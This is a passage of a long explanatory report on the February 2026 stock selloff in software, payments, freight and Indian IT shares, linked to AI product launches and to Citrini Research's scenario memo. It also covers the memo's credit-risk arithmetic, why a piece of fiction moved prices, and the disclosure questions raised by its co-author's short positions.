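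But r = 1.5 means that debt payments take two-thirds of the household's income, far more than a careful lender would normally allow. A household that spends one-third of its income on debt has r = 3, and the same formula gives very different results:

| Fall in income | Debt takes two-thirds of income | Debt takes one-third of income |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | Almost 0% |
| 20% | 18% | Almost 0% |
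| 30% | 40% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 92% | 2.1% |
| 75% | Almost 100% | 92% |

The true figure is probably between the two columns, because the formula leaves nothing for food and other essentials. Still, a typical prime borrower could withstand the general fall in wages in the memo. The danger is a loss of income as large as the product manager's 75%, though a partner's salary or a few months of savings would reduce even that risk.

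A borrower who can't pay may also be able to sell. Someone who bought a $1 million home with a 20% down payment owes at most $800,000. After the memo's 11% fall in San Francisco prices, the home is worth $890,000, enough to repay the mortgage and usually the costs of selling. People who bought years earlier generally have more equity. According to Yicai's summary of the Federal Reserve's November report, most American homeowners had substantial equity, and household debt was below its historical median relative to GDP. But if many people in one city had to sell at once, prices could fall by much more than 11%, especially since likely buyers would work in the same industries.

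Chen sets three conditions for a mortgage crisis that threatens the financial system. Incomes must stay low, many similar borrowers must lose income at the same time, and they must be unable to refinance or renegotiate. AI could cause the first two, but the third depends on interest rates, house prices and lenders. He also says severe local crashes do not necessarily lead to national ones, citing Detroit, where house prices fell by 40% as carmaking declined, and Houston, where they fell by 30% after the oil bust of the 1980s.

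The total loss would depend heavily on house prices. Suppose households that lose a main income owe a tenth of the $13 trillion in mortgage debt, and a quarter of what they owe goes into default. If lenders recover 80% of the defaulted debt, they lose $65 billion, or 0.5% of all mortgage debt. If lower house prices cut the recovery to 60%, they lose $130 billion. These proportions are invented, but they show why falling home prices worry the memo's narrator more than the first missed payments.

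Central banks could limit both kinds of crisis. The Federal Reserve could buy mortgage bonds, as it did after 2008, so that fewer investors had to sell at low prices. Buying private loans would be harder because they rarely trade and have no reliable price. Lower interest rates would help borrowers directly. If the rate on a new $800,000 thirty-year mortgage fell from 6.5% to 5%, the monthly payment would drop about 15%, from $5,057 to $4,295. That would offset a modest pay cut, but a borrower with the product manager's Uber income would still owe more each month than she earned, and would probably fail the income check for a new loan.

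## What fell in February 2026, and by how much

Citrini Research's memo sets its market crash in November 2027, but shares in several of the industries it describes were already falling when Citrini published it. The memo's narrator mentions "the Q1 2026 software crash" as something readers will remember. Traders called this the AI scare trade, because investors were selling shares in any company they thought AI might disrupt. By 13 February the selling had spread from software to trucking and real estate, according to Axios' *The AI scare trade accelerates* (2026).

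### The selling before the memo

Most rounds of selling followed a product announcement:

| Date | Shares | Announcement | Examples of falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Legal and business data | Anthropic's office plug-ins | Thomson Reuters 16%, RELX 14% |
| 9 February | Insurance brokers | Insurance apps built with ChatGPT | Willis Towers Watson 12%, Gallagher 9.9% |
| 10 February | Wealth managers | Altruist's tax-planning tool | Raymond James 8.8%, LPL 8.3% |
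| 11-12 February | Property services | None clear | Cushman & Wakefield 24% over two days |
| 12 February | Freight | Algorhythm's logistics software | RXO 20%, Landstar 16% |
| 20 February | Cybersecurity | Anthropic's code scanner | JFrog nearly 25%, Okta more than 9% |

The first round of selling began after Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, released plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, on 30 January. The plug-ins let Cowork take on legal, sales, marketing and data-analysis tasks. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed* gives the falls at the big legal publishers the following Tuesday. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) also reported drops of 19.7% at LegalZoom, 11.2% at the advertising group Omnicom, and 6-12% at four large London companies, including Experian and Pearson.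 Some of these shares had already been weak for a long time, and RELX had lost almost half its value in a year.

Two days later, Ford and Reinicke (2026) calculated in *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI’s path* that the software shares in one exchange-traded fund (a basket of shares that trades like a single share) had lost almost $1 trillion in seven days. More than $17.7 billion of loans to American technology companies had dropped to distressed prices within four weeks. The companies' results did not explain these declines. ServiceNow and Salesforce had not missed their earnings numbers or told investors that they were losing customers to AI.

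The link between an announcement and a fall in share prices was often loose, as it was for the insurance brokers. Hughes (2026), in *Insurance Broker Stocks Sink as AI App Sparks Disruption Fears*, linked their fall to Insurify, an online marketplace whose app uses ChatGPT to compare car insurance. But Insurify had launched the app six days earlier, and Willis Towers Watson, Gallagher and Aon mainly serve businesses, which do not buy cover that way. Towfighi, in *Why the ‘AI scare trade’ might not be done*, cited a different app, from the Madrid startup Tuio. Robinson (2026), in *The February 9 Fallacy*, blamed both apps, put the brokers' combined loss at more than $20 billion, and argued that the market had misjudged the brokers. The main index of European insurers' shares also fell, but only by 1.3%, according to Snape, in *AI vs brokers*.

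The wealth managers' fall was also hard to justify. Tiger Brokers' *Wealth Management Stocks Take a Hit. Blame AI* describes Altruist as a supplier of technology to independent financial advisers. ThinkAdvisor's *Wealth Manager Stocks Sink as Altruist Releases AI Tax Tool* (2026) explains that Altruist's new tool helps those advisers tailor tax strategies to their clients, so it could make some of them more productive without replacing them.

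Algorhythm Holdings, the freight company behind the selling on 12 February, had a market value of $6 million and had sold karaoke machines until 2024. It announced that its software let customers move three to four times as much freight without a matching increase in staff. SupplyChainBrain's *Former Karaoke Company Drags Logistics Into the ‘AI Scare Trade’* reported that the much larger freight broker C.H. Robinson fell 24% at one point that day and finished 15% lower. In Europe, Kuehne + Nagel lost 13% and DSV 11%.

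The S&P 500 lost 1.6% that day and the Nasdaq composite, which has more technology companies, lost 2%, according to Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*. Some losses had other causes, such as Cisco's 12.3% drop after it warned of thinner profit margins, which analysts linked to the price of computer memory. Choe also reported that strategists at the bank UBS had warned that fear of AI could raise borrowing costs even for strong companies. In their worst case, expensive credit would cut short the AI boom, whereas in the memo's scenario data-centre spending continues through the crisis.

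The last round of selling before the memo came on Friday 20 February, when Anthropic released Claude Code Security, a tool that scans software for weaknesses and suggests repairs for a person to review. Shares in CrowdStrike, a large security company, fell nearly 8%. Asianet Newsable's *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall* (2026) quoted Barclays calling the selling "incongruent" because the bank did not think the tool competed with any company it covered. Citrini Research published the memo two days later.

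### Prices on Monday 23 February

The S&P 500 fell 1.0% on Monday, the Dow Jones Industrial Average 1.7% and the Nasdaq 1.1%, according to *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026). The S&P 500 closed at 6,837.75, five points above its level on 12 February. The yield on ten-year government bonds fell from 4.08% to 4.03% as investors moved into safer assets. Only 27% of stocks rose, according to TheStreet Pro.

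European indexes moved less. Newsquawk's *US Market Wrap* (2026) shows that Germany's fell 1.1%, London's barely changed, and Italy's and Spain's rose about half a percent. Those markets close about two hours after New York opens, so they missed most of the American session.

Individual companies fell much further than the indexes:

| Company | Business | In the memo? | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Express | Cards | Yes | 7.2% |
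| Mastercard | Cards | Yes | 5.8% |
| Visa | Cards | Yes | 4.5% |
| DoorDash | Delivery | Yes | About 7% |
| Monday.com | Software | Yes | About 7% |
| Salesforce | Software | Yes | About 5% |
| Blackstone and KKR | Private equity and credit | Yes | About 7.5% during the session |
| Blue Owl | Private credit | Yes | 3.4% |
| IBM | Computers and consulting | No | 13.2% |
| CrowdStrike | Cybersecurity | No | 9.8% |
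| AppLovin | Advertising software | No | 9.1% |
| Oracle | Software | No | 4.6% |

IBM's figure comes from Reuters' *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026), and those for Blue Owl, CrowdStrike and AppLovin come from Choe. Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026) gives the falls for the card companies, Salesforce and Oracle, and Quartz gives those for DoorDash and Monday.com. Reports differ on a few other companies. Deep News' *Software and Payment Stocks Decline in U.S. Market* gives figures for Blackstone and KKR from before the close, while TheStreet Pro reported that both fell more than 8%.

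The Dow fell further than the S&P 500 partly because it has only 30 members, including IBM, American Express and Salesforce. If all 30 counted equally, those three would have taken about 0.85% off the index, half of its fall. This is a rough guide because the Dow gives more weight to companies with higher share prices.

### Tariffs, COBOL and other news

The memo came out amid other major news. On Friday the Supreme Court had struck down President Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs. He announced a replacement tariff of 10% the same day and raised it to 15% on Saturday. Choe's Associated Press report put the tariffs first among the causes of Monday's fall and investors' fear of AI second, and did not mention the memo. Newsquawk, a news service for traders, put AI first and wrote that the fears had "seemingly sparked" from Citrini Research's memo.

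The pattern of falls makes tariffs an unlikely main cause. TheStreet Pro listed retailers and Apple among the day's safe havens, although both import many of the goods they sell. Card companies and private-credit managers import very little, yet they fell sharply. Tariffs may still have made investors more nervous, and they explain the weakness in German shares better than the memo does, since Germany exports heavily to the United States.

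Timing is less helpful for telling whether the tariff or the memo caused the selloff. Sosnick (2026) noted in *Mr. Market’s Malign Mood* that share futures had fallen overnight but the S&P 500 opened almost flat and briefly rose. Then software shares began to drop, followed by financial shares. Investors had known about the 15% tariff since Saturday, so a late reaction to it would be odd, but the memo had also been out since Sunday. A long essay takes longer to spread than a presidential announcement, which might explain the delay.

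IBM also had bad news of its own on Monday, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Code tool could help modernise software written in COBOL, an old programming language that banks, insurers and governments still run on IBM's mainframe computers. Anthropic wrote that this work had once required "armies of consultants". Investors could see a threat to IBM's consulting fees and to its hold on customers who had found moving their old software too expensive. IBM's shares had their worst day since October 2000.

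The memo does not mention IBM or COBOL, and even Brady's (2026) article about the memo, *The viral ‘Ghost GDP’ essay predicting a devastating AI doom loop*, attributed IBM's fall to Anthropic. Vlastelica (2026), in *IBM Sinks Most Since 2000 as Anthropic Touts COBOL Modernization*, put the shares' loss for February at 27%, which implies that they had already fallen about 16% before that Monday.

Cybersecurity shares fell for a second day after Friday's launch, and CrowdStrike lost about 17% over the two sessions. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that a fund of cybersecurity shares reached its lowest level since November 2023. Other large falls that day had nothing to do with AI. United Airlines dropped 5.2% as a snowstorm cancelled thousands of flights, and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk lost 16.4% after a disappointing trial.

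### What the memo can account for

Traders blamed the memo for falls in software and payments shares, according to a CNBC report cited by DIGIT. Its co-author, Alap Shah, told Bloomberg TV that he had expected a small reaction and that this one was "definitely larger", the Taipei Times reported.

Economists often estimate the effect of news on a company by subtracting the market's move from the company's own. On 23 February, American Express fell 6.2 percentage points more than the S&P 500, and Mastercard fell 4.8 points more. But the method works only if nothing else has happened to the company. IBM and United Airlines also fell more than the index, by 12.2 and 4.2 points, but the obvious causes were Anthropic's announcement for IBM and the snow for United.

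There is little sign that software companies named in the memo fell further than similar companies outside it. Salesforce fell about 5%, and ServiceNow was down 4.3% during the session. Oracle, which the memo leaves out, fell 4.6%, and a fund of software shares fell 4.8%. Monday.com fell further, but AppLovin, which is also absent from the memo, fell further still. AppLovin had already fallen 19.7% on 12 February, the day it reported better profits than analysts expected.

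This comparison would miss the memo's effect on companies it does not name, because an investor convinced by it might have sold every software company. The memo and Anthropic's new tools could both have contributed to the software fund's 4.8% fall, and it is impossible to tell from prices alone how much each contributed.

The evidence is stronger for card companies. The earlier rounds of selling had centred on other industries, and reports of Monday's trading did not mention a rival product aimed at cards. The order of the falls also matches the memo's argument. In Citrini Research's scenario, American Express suffers most, and Visa recovers better than Mastercard because of its work on stablecoins. On the day, American Express fell furthest of the three and Visa least. Jaupi, in *Credit Card Stocks Fall After Citrini AI Report*, reported that Capital One, a bank the memo also names, fell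 roughly 8%.

Fear of recession alone could have produced much the same order. American Express and Capital One lend to their cardholders and lose money when those customers stop paying, while Visa and Mastercard mostly process payments. Even so, the memo was the most prominent new reason that weekend to worry about well-paid cardholders. PayPal, which the memo doesn't name, would have been a useful comparison, but reports of possible takeover bids for it came out the same day.

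DoorDash also had no reported news of its own, and it fell about 7%. Uber, whose delivery business appears in the memo too, lost more than 4%. The memo's effect on the private-credit managers is harder to judge, because investors had been selling shares of lenders to software companies for weeks. Blackstone and KKR, which both appear in the memo's credit crisis, fell sharply. Blue Owl, which helped finance the Zendesk buyout, had already lost about 28% in 2026 before falling another 3.4% on Monday.

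The memo therefore probably caused a good part of the falls in card and delivery shares, and some of the falls in private-credit managers' shares. It had little to do with the falls in IBM and cybersecurity shares. Its effect on the market as a whole was modest at most, since the S&P 500's entire fall was 72 points, compared with 109 on 12 February.

About nine-tenths of the software fund's fall also came before the memo was published. The Taipei Times reported that Monday's drop left the fund about 35% below its September 2025 peak. If the peak is 100, the fund stood at about 68 on the Friday before the memo and 65 after Monday's trading.

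### After 23 February

Share prices recovered a little on Tuesday. Latest News Todays' *AI-linked fears roil some corners of Wall Street* credited part of the rebound in software to Anthropic, which had announced new connections between its AI and existing software products. Anthropic had also set off three of the month's falls. The S&P 500 was roughly level for the year. In Asia, the chipmakers TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix each gained more than 2.5% and reached record highs. Their gains fit the memo's list of winners, but South Korean shares had also jumped on 12 February, when shares in American freight and software companies were falling.

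The S&P 500's software index lost 10% in February, which left it 30% below its September peak, according to Disruption Banking. It had therefore fallen about 22% from that peak before the month began. Shares in Indian IT companies also fell in February, as investors worried that AI would replace the work these companies sell to foreign clients.

The war with Iran began on Saturday 28 February, so there were only five trading days between the memo and a much larger shock, and Nvidia reported its results midway through them. The war pushed up energy prices in March. Expensive fuel leaves households with less to spend on other things, and the inflation it causes can keep interest rates high. Both effects hurt card companies, delivery apps and heavily indebted software businesses, whether or not AI is replacing workers. A share price at the end of March would reflect all of this, so comparing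 it with the price on 20 February would not reliably measure the memo's lasting effect.

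## Why a piece of fiction moved share prices

In theory, a share price moves when investors learn something new about a company's future profits. The memo contained very little such information. Krugman said it "brought no new facts to the table", and Cowen said in The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026) that little of it rested on sound macroeconomics.

American courts draw a similar line when shareholders sue after a short-seller's report lowers a share price. According to Fortune (2025), judges ask whether the report revealed new, credible information or merely compiled what was already public. The memo mostly compiled public information and added invented headlines. Yet American Express and DoorDash each fell about 7% the next day, and nobody reported other news that would explain the drops.

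### How the story spread

Robert Shiller, a Yale economist who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics, has long argued that popular stories can move markets and whole economies. In his 2017 lecture *Narrative Economics*, which he later expanded into a book, he described the spread of a story with the equations epidemiologists use for a disease. In simplified form:

daily growth in the number of people spreading the story = c × S − r

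Here S is the share of people who have not heard the story, c is the number of people each spreader would reach in a day if nobody had heard it, and r is the share of spreaders who lose interest each day. The equation has no term for whether the story is true. If c is 0.6 and r is 0.2, the number of spreaders grows by 40% a day at first. It stops growing once two-thirds of people have heard the story, because 0.6 × ⅓ = 0.2.

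The memo was free, and Citrini Research had more than 119,000 subscribers, according to the Taipei Times. Van Geelen also had a reputation for spotting trouble early. He had publicly bet against Silicon Valley Bank a few months before it collapsed in 2023, Fahrutdinov reported in *"Alchemist" who earned 200%*. flyingpenguin's *Citrini AI Bear Porn is a Lesson in Helplessness*, a hostile blog post, argues that the memo's Bloomberg-style headlines and stock symbols gave the fiction the authority of real analysis, and that a disclaimer in the preface could not undo this.

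Michael Burry endorsed the memo's pessimism more than its argument in a Monday post reported by Asianet Newsable. His earlier worry was nearly the opposite. According to Ren (2025), in *Does Michael Burry Get Value Investing... or AI?*, he had accused the big cloud companies of inflating their earnings, and his fund had bought options that would gain value if Nvidia or Palantir fell. In the memo's scenario, AI works extremely well, and Nvidia still reports record revenue as the economy weakens.

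Citrini Research shares Shiller's interest in stories. Lit Hub's *This week, the stock market lost $200 billion over a short story* quotes the firm's belief that "narratives drive markets more than any other factor". But the epidemic model explains why so many people read the memo, not why some of them sold shares.

### Joining separate risks together

Investors already knew that AI might hurt software companies, that these companies had borrowed from private-credit funds, and that life insurers had money in the loans. The memo connected these risks to a single cause.

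This kind of link can change prices without new data. Suppose an investor has $100 in each of three companies: a software supplier, a private-credit manager and a card network. She thinks each has a 10% chance of losing half its value. If the risks are unrelated, the chance that all three fall together is 0.1%. If AI would cause all three falls, the chance is 10%. Her expected loss is $15 either way, but the portfolio is much riskier if the falls are linked, so she will pay less for it.

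The story could also have raised investors' estimate of the chance of a crash. The S&P 500 falls 38% in the memo, so each extra percentage point of probability should take about 0.38% off the index today. Even if the memo caused all of Monday's 1.0% fall, the estimated probability would have had to rise by less than 3 points. An investor who had never considered the scenario, and then accepted van Geelen's lower estimate of 10%, would have valued the index almost 4% lower.

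Few investors seem to have believed the whole scenario. Household spending collapses in the memo, so anyone who believed it should have sold retail stocks, but those were among Monday's safe havens. The selling fits a narrower fear that AI would hurt software suppliers and middleman businesses. Investors also still welcomed layoffs. When the payments company Block announced on Thursday that it would cut 40% of its workforce, and its chief executive credited AI tools, its shares jumped 25%, according to Prof G Media's *Did Markets Overreact to Citrini’s AI Scenario?*.

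### Attention and the companies it named

An investor who thinks a story is nonsense may still sell because of it. Suppose an owner thinks her share is fairly priced at $100 but expects frightened readers to push the price down to $93. She can sell now, buy it back at $93 and make $7. By naming companies, Citrini Research told owners which shares other readers might sell.

Matt Levine of Bloomberg thought almost any such announcement would move share prices in February. In a passage quoted by Observational Epidemiology's *More takes on Citrini* (2026), he wrote that he had "never seen a market" in which publishing a negative view was so likely to move a price. He joked that a person could go on television, say a company's name, pause, say "AI" and leave, and its stock would drop 10%.

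Old news has moved share prices before. In May 1998 the New York Times ran a Sunday front-page story about a promising cancer treatment, and shares in EntreMed, the small company with rights to it, rose from about $12 to about $52 in one trading day. The Times had already reported the research more than five months earlier. Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev, who studied the episode, found that the shares were still above $30 three weeks later. Since a burst of attention can change a price for weeks, the lack of a full rebound in February 2026 does not prove that investors had learned anything.

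Attention explains the falls in card and delivery shares better than the falls in software shares. The software companies that the memo named did not clearly fall further than those it left out, so readers' worry seems to have spread to the whole industry. The memo's choice of companies also seems less carefully researched than the falls might suggest. It describes Discover's shares dropping more than 10% in 2027, but they stopped trading when Capital One bought the company in May 2025.

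### Nervous investors with similar portfolios

Krugman compared the memo with Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which presented a Martian invasion as a series of news bulletins. He thought both audiences were ready to panic, the listeners because of the Depression and approaching war in Europe, and the investors because of Trump's tariffs and a possible attack on Iran. According to Fahrutdinov, van Geelen similarly told Bloomberg that he thought investors had already been worrying about AI's indirect effects on established companies, and that the memo had given them a worst case to react to.

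A fall in share prices can grow larger when many funds hold similar portfolios. Suppose ten funds own the same software share and each has a rule to sell after a 5% loss. Once the price has dropped 5%, all ten must sell, even if some of their managers thought the story was silly. A week before the memo, Pringle (2026) reported in *Trillion-dollar AI market wipeout* that investors had been betting on almost every technology company to win. This supports the idea that they were too optimistic, but figures for how many funds held the same shares would be better evidence that their portfolios were similar.

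The best evidence that investors were already nervous is that a former karaoke company had helped drag down the shares of a large freight broker earlier that month. After that, even an investor who doubted Citrini's scenario could think that a well-written 7,000-word essay would also push prices down. The Odd Lots hosts made the same point about the recovery, which they thought showed a lack of confidence because neither one essay nor the reply from Citadel Securities should have been able to move prices in a confident market.

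But nervousness does not explain which shares people sell. Investors had been anxious for weeks, yet they did not sell card companies heavily until the first trading day after an essay about card fees came out. The essay probably turned their anxiety towards new companies, and the anxiety made the falls larger than the essay's evidence justified.

### Why a small change in growth matters so much

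Much of a fast-growing company's value comes from cash it will produce many years from now. To estimate that value, an investor forecasts the cash for each year and discounts it, since a dollar later is worth less than a dollar today:

value = CF₁ ÷ (1 + r) + CF₂ ÷ (1 + r)² + CF₃ ÷ (1 + r)³ + …

CF₁ is next year's cash flow, CF₂ is the following year's, and r is the discount rate, the yearly return the investor requires. If r is 10%, $110 next year is worth $100 now.

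Suppose two companies each produced $100 million of cash this year. Investors expect one to grow by 15% a year for ten years and the other by 3%. After that, they expect both to grow by 3% a year for ever. The table shows what happens at a 10% discount rate if investors reduce each ten-year growth rate by a fifth:

| | Fast-growing company | Slow-growing company |
|---|---|---|
| Growth over ten years | 15%, cut to 12% | 3%, cut to 2.4% |
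| Next year's cash | $115 million, cut to $112 million | $103 million, cut to $102.4 million |
| Value today | $3,582 million, cut to $2,868 million | $1,471 million, cut to $1,408 million |
| Fall in value | 20% | 4% |

The fast-growing company's cash next year is only 2.6% lower than investors had expected. By the tenth year the gap has widened to 23%, and it never closes. The price falls so far because nearly two-thirds of the company's original value came from cash it would produce after the tenth year. The example also shows how ServiceNow and Salesforce could lose so much of their value before they had missed an earnings forecast.

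A fall as large as the software fund's 4.8% on Monday would require a much smaller revision to forecast growth, from 15% to about 14.3%. No analyst can forecast ten years of growth that precisely, so a disturbing essay could easily change an estimate by that much.

Higher interest rates can have the same effect, but they did not cause Monday's fall, because the yield on ten-year government bonds dropped by 0.05 percentage points. Lowering the discount rate by that amount would have raised the fast-growing company's value by slightly less than 1%. Investors must have expected less growth or wanted a higher return for taking the risk. If they had required a return of 11% instead of 10%, the company would have lost 15% of its value with no change in its forecasts.

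### Credit for falls with other causes

The memo also gave journalists and traders a convenient explanation. Benzinga's *Jim Cramer Slams Citrini Research's 'Dystopian' 2028 AI Thesis* (2026) called it a primary catalyst for the Dow's 822-point drop, though part of that drop came from IBM's fall after Anthropic's announcement. FXStreet's *The Citrini report* (2026) noted that people had "suddenly cited" the memo as the cause, and asked whether the market's fall was really about AI.

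Greenberg, in *How Dangerous Is This Market?*, repeated a market saying that "stories follow mood", meaning that people feel like selling first and then look for a reason, just as they had found reasons to buy Nvidia the year before. Shiller found some support for this after the crash of October 1987, when American shares lost more than a fifth of their value in a day. He sent questionnaires to investors that week, and they rated the fall in prices itself as more important than any item of economic news. A similar survey of people who sold on 23 February would show most directly how many had read the memo and how many had only seen prices falling.

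Even the comparison with Welles may support this explanation. flyingpenguin points out that the 1938 panic was largely a myth. Most listeners understood that the broadcast was fiction, but newspapers, which competed with radio, ran stories about the panic for weeks.

The saying fits software shares well, since most of their fall came before the memo, but fits card companies badly because their shares had no earlier slump for the memo to explain.

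### What van Geelen said afterwards

Van Geelen told Odd Lots that if he had expected 30 million views, he "would not have mentioned single stocks at all" and would have written about whole industries. According to Fahrutdinov, van Geelen also told Bloomberg that he would not have made the memo free if he had known shares would react.

He had written the memo for investors, who can benefit from ten scenarios even if only one proves right and makes them money. He said he would probably have written something optimistic for a general audience. His own central forecast was closer to his critics' than to the memo's, and he expected the disruption to take 5 to 15 years. He thanked his critics for reminding people that it was still 2026, and complained that readers ignored disclaimers even in bold capitals.

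He still stood by the memo as a scenario worth considering. The reaction worried him in another way, because so many of the people who replied seemed sure that everything would turn out well. He was also surprised that week when he asked a critic why they disagreed so strongly and the critic sent him an answer written by Claude.

### Short positions and disclosure

Two days after the memo appeared, Shah said on Bloomberg TV that Lotus had "a set of shorts" against businesses it expected AI to disrupt. The Taipei Times reported that he also said the fund owned a lot of chip shares. Because of its shorts, the fund could have profited from Monday's falls. For example, a $10 million short position in American Express would have gained about $720,000 that day.

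The memo did not mention these positions. The version on the firm's website in June named Shah twice, as a friend who "posed the question" in the preface and as "our co-author, Alap Shah of LOTUS" in the acknowledgements. A reader could have worked out that a fund manager was involved, but not that his fund would gain if certain shares fell. Lotus's filing five days before the memo, which Blarkad lists, would not have revealed this either, because such filings leave out short positions.

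Critics also objected to a change in how the memo described Shah's role. flyingpenguin alleges that the original email to subscribers said "CitriniResearch & LOTUS have written this", and that the friendlier wording appeared on the website after the market had moved. Braun & Brains' *Wall Street Panicked over a Sci-Fi Substack on AI* also reports that readers noticed the difference. If the account is right, the edit made a hedge fund's involvement less obvious, though the acknowledgements still named the fund.

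Both critics write that Lotus had bet against companies in the memo, which goes further than Shah's reported remarks. He described a type of business and named no company. That type clearly includes many of the memo's examples, so the inference is reasonable. But neither critic identifies a particular position, or shows that Lotus opened one because of the memo or closed one after Monday's fall.

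According to Fahrutdinov, Van Geelen answered that Citrini Research had no short positions in ServiceNow, DoorDash or American Express, and that its portfolio included Nvidia and Alphabet and was not built for a crisis. His answer covers three of the companies in the memo and does not deal with Lotus. The firm does bet against shares at times. Its guide to trading market themes advises readers when to open and close short positions, and gives the example of shorting Pets.com and putting the profits into Amazon.

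American law does not require everyone who publishes an opinion about a share to disclose a position in it. The main fraud rule, Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), bans false statements of important facts in connection with buying or selling securities, as well as statements that mislead by leaving out something important. Analysts at brokerage firms must also disclose their financial interest in companies they write about, and anyone whom a company pays to promote its shares must say so. Publishers of general newsletters usually fall outside the rules for investment advisers.

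A fund manager also has duties to the fund's own investors. Troutman Pepper (2024), a law firm, described an SEC case against the fund adviser Anson, which had worked with publishers of negative research and timed its trades around their reports. The SEC objected that Anson had disclosed its short positions to investors but not this cooperation or its payments to the publishers.

The legal limits on published opinion became a little clearer in June 2026, when a Los Angeles jury convicted Andrew Left of securities fraud. Left founded Citron Research, a different firm from Citrini despite the similar name. *DOJ Secures Securities Fraud Verdict Against Short Seller* (Anders, Flodr and Holt, 2026) explains that prosecutors accused him of taking positions before he published, then closing them quickly while telling the public that he stood behind much lower target prices. He allegedly made more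 than $21 million this way, and hid payments from hedge funds while presenting his work as independent. The jury convicted him on 13 counts and acquitted him on four, and he was expected to appeal.

Institutional Investor reported that before the trial, Left asked the SEC for a rule stating which trades by commentators are illegal, because none existed. After the trial, Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale, said in Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers* that the verdict would frighten short-sellers into silence.

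The case against Left relied on what he had told the public about his own trading and independence. The memo gives no target price for a share to buy or sell today and does not discuss its authors' trading. But its preface claims that exploring a neglected scenario was the "sole intent", which would be misleading if either author had also meant to profit from the reaction. Shah's comment that he had expected only a small reaction is evidence against that motive, but he had an interest in saying so. Lotus's trading records for the days around 22 February would be much better evidence, but the fund has no general duty to publish them.

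## India's software exporters and China's worries about jobs

Outside the United States, India suffers most in the memo. Its software exporters sell the work of engineers who earn far less than Americans, and Citrini Research imagines AI destroying that advantage within two years. The passage is only one paragraph long, but it names Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys and Wipro, three of India's best-known companies. *Contract cancellations at TCS, Infosys, Wipro, ghost GDP and S&P 500* (Mudgill, 2026) reported the passage to Indian investors on the morning of 24 February.

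### From cheap code to a weaker rupee

In the scenario, the cost of running an AI coding agent falls to little more than the cost of its electricity, and foreign clients cancel contracts with the three companies at a growing rate through 2027. India, which had exported more than $200 billion of IT services a year, earns fewer dollars. The lost income causes the rupee's 18% fall and leads to the talks with the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency.

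AI can hurt Indian exporters even if their engineers remain much cheaper than American ones. Suppose a project needs ten developers for a year, at $150,000 each in the United States or $30,000 each in India. Moving the project to India saves $1.2 million. If AI lets two developers do the same work, moving it saves only $240,000. Indian labour still costs 80% less, but the client may decide that saving $240,000 is not worth the trouble of managing a team overseas.

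The lost wages are also harder to replace than in the memo's American scenario. When an American company replaces its own staff, some of the savings go to American shareholders, who spend or invest part of them at home. When it cancels an Indian contract, the savings stay in America while workers in Bengaluru lose their wages. According to the Indian investment firm Marcellus, the four largest listed exporters increased their revenue by 15.8% a year between the 2005 and 2020 financial years and took on more than a million people, whose salaries supported housing, shops and services in several big cities.

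The rupee enters the story because exporters earn dollars but pay most of their staff in rupees. They sell dollars to buy rupees, and importers of oil and machinery buy the dollars. If exporters have fewer to sell, each dollar costs more rupees. The current account records these flows, along with investment income and money that Indians abroad send home. Business Standard's *India's current account deficit at $19.2 bn in Sept quarter* (2026) gives most of the figures for July to September, and the transfers are what remains:

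| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Trade in goods | −88.6 |
| Trade in services | +53.9 |
| Investment and other primary income | −21.7 |
| Money sent home and other transfers | about +37.2 |
| Current account | −19.2 |

The memo mistakenly describes IT services as the largest contributor to India's "current account surplus". India usually has a deficit. Free Press Journal's *India Records USD 7.1 Billion Current Account Surplus In Q4 FY26* (2026) reported a surplus for January to March but a deficit of $25.2 billion, or 0.6% of GDP, for the full year. This makes India look more exposed than the memo implies, because it has no surplus to offset a loss of services income. The July-September deficit was 2% of GDP. It would have been about 3% if net income from services had been a fifth lower, and more than 7% without that income.

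However, a weaker rupee would slow the damage, an effect the memo leaves out. At 92 rupees to the dollar, a $100 contract brings in 9,200 rupees. If the rupee fell 18%, a dollar would be worth about 112 rupees, so an exporter could cut its dollar price by 18% and still collect 9,200. This would help it compete with rivals in Poland or Mexico, but not with an AI agent that does the whole job for a few dollars.

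### Indian shares in February

Indian IT shares, like American software shares, had been falling for weeks before the memo. On 4 February, the day after Anthropic's office plug-ins drove down the shares of legal publishers in New York and London, the Nifty IT index of Indian technology companies lost 5.87%. Business Standard's *Quick Wrap* (2026) put Infosys's fall at 7.26% and TCS's at 7.01%, on a day when the broader Indian market rose slightly. The index dropped about 6% again during trading on 12 February. Rediff's *What Caused Nifty IT's 6% Fall On Thu?* (2026) attributed the drop to fear of AI and fading hopes of an early cut in American interest rates. By then the industry's shares had lost 4.6 trillion rupees (roughly $50 billion) in value since 4 February.

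Reporters linked the memo to the fall on Tuesday 24 February. According to ThePrint's *Indian IT stock selloff deepens on AI scare after Citrini report* (2026), a Bloomberg story, the index fell as much as 5.3%, and TCS, Infosys and Wipro each lost more than 3%. Two internet companies fell further, with the food-delivery group Eternal losing 6% and the used-car marketplace Cartrade losing 10%. The memo names neither company, but both earn fees as middlemen.

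Citrini Research published the memo at about 1 a.m. on Monday, Indian time, so traders in Mumbai could have read it before trading opened that day. The index fell steeply on Tuesday, after American software shares dropped, which suggests that much of the memo's effect reached India through New York. The memo also came late in the month's decline. The index was down about 21% for February by Tuesday, and if that figure includes the whole 5.3% drop, roughly four-fifths of the decline had happened before Tuesday's session began.

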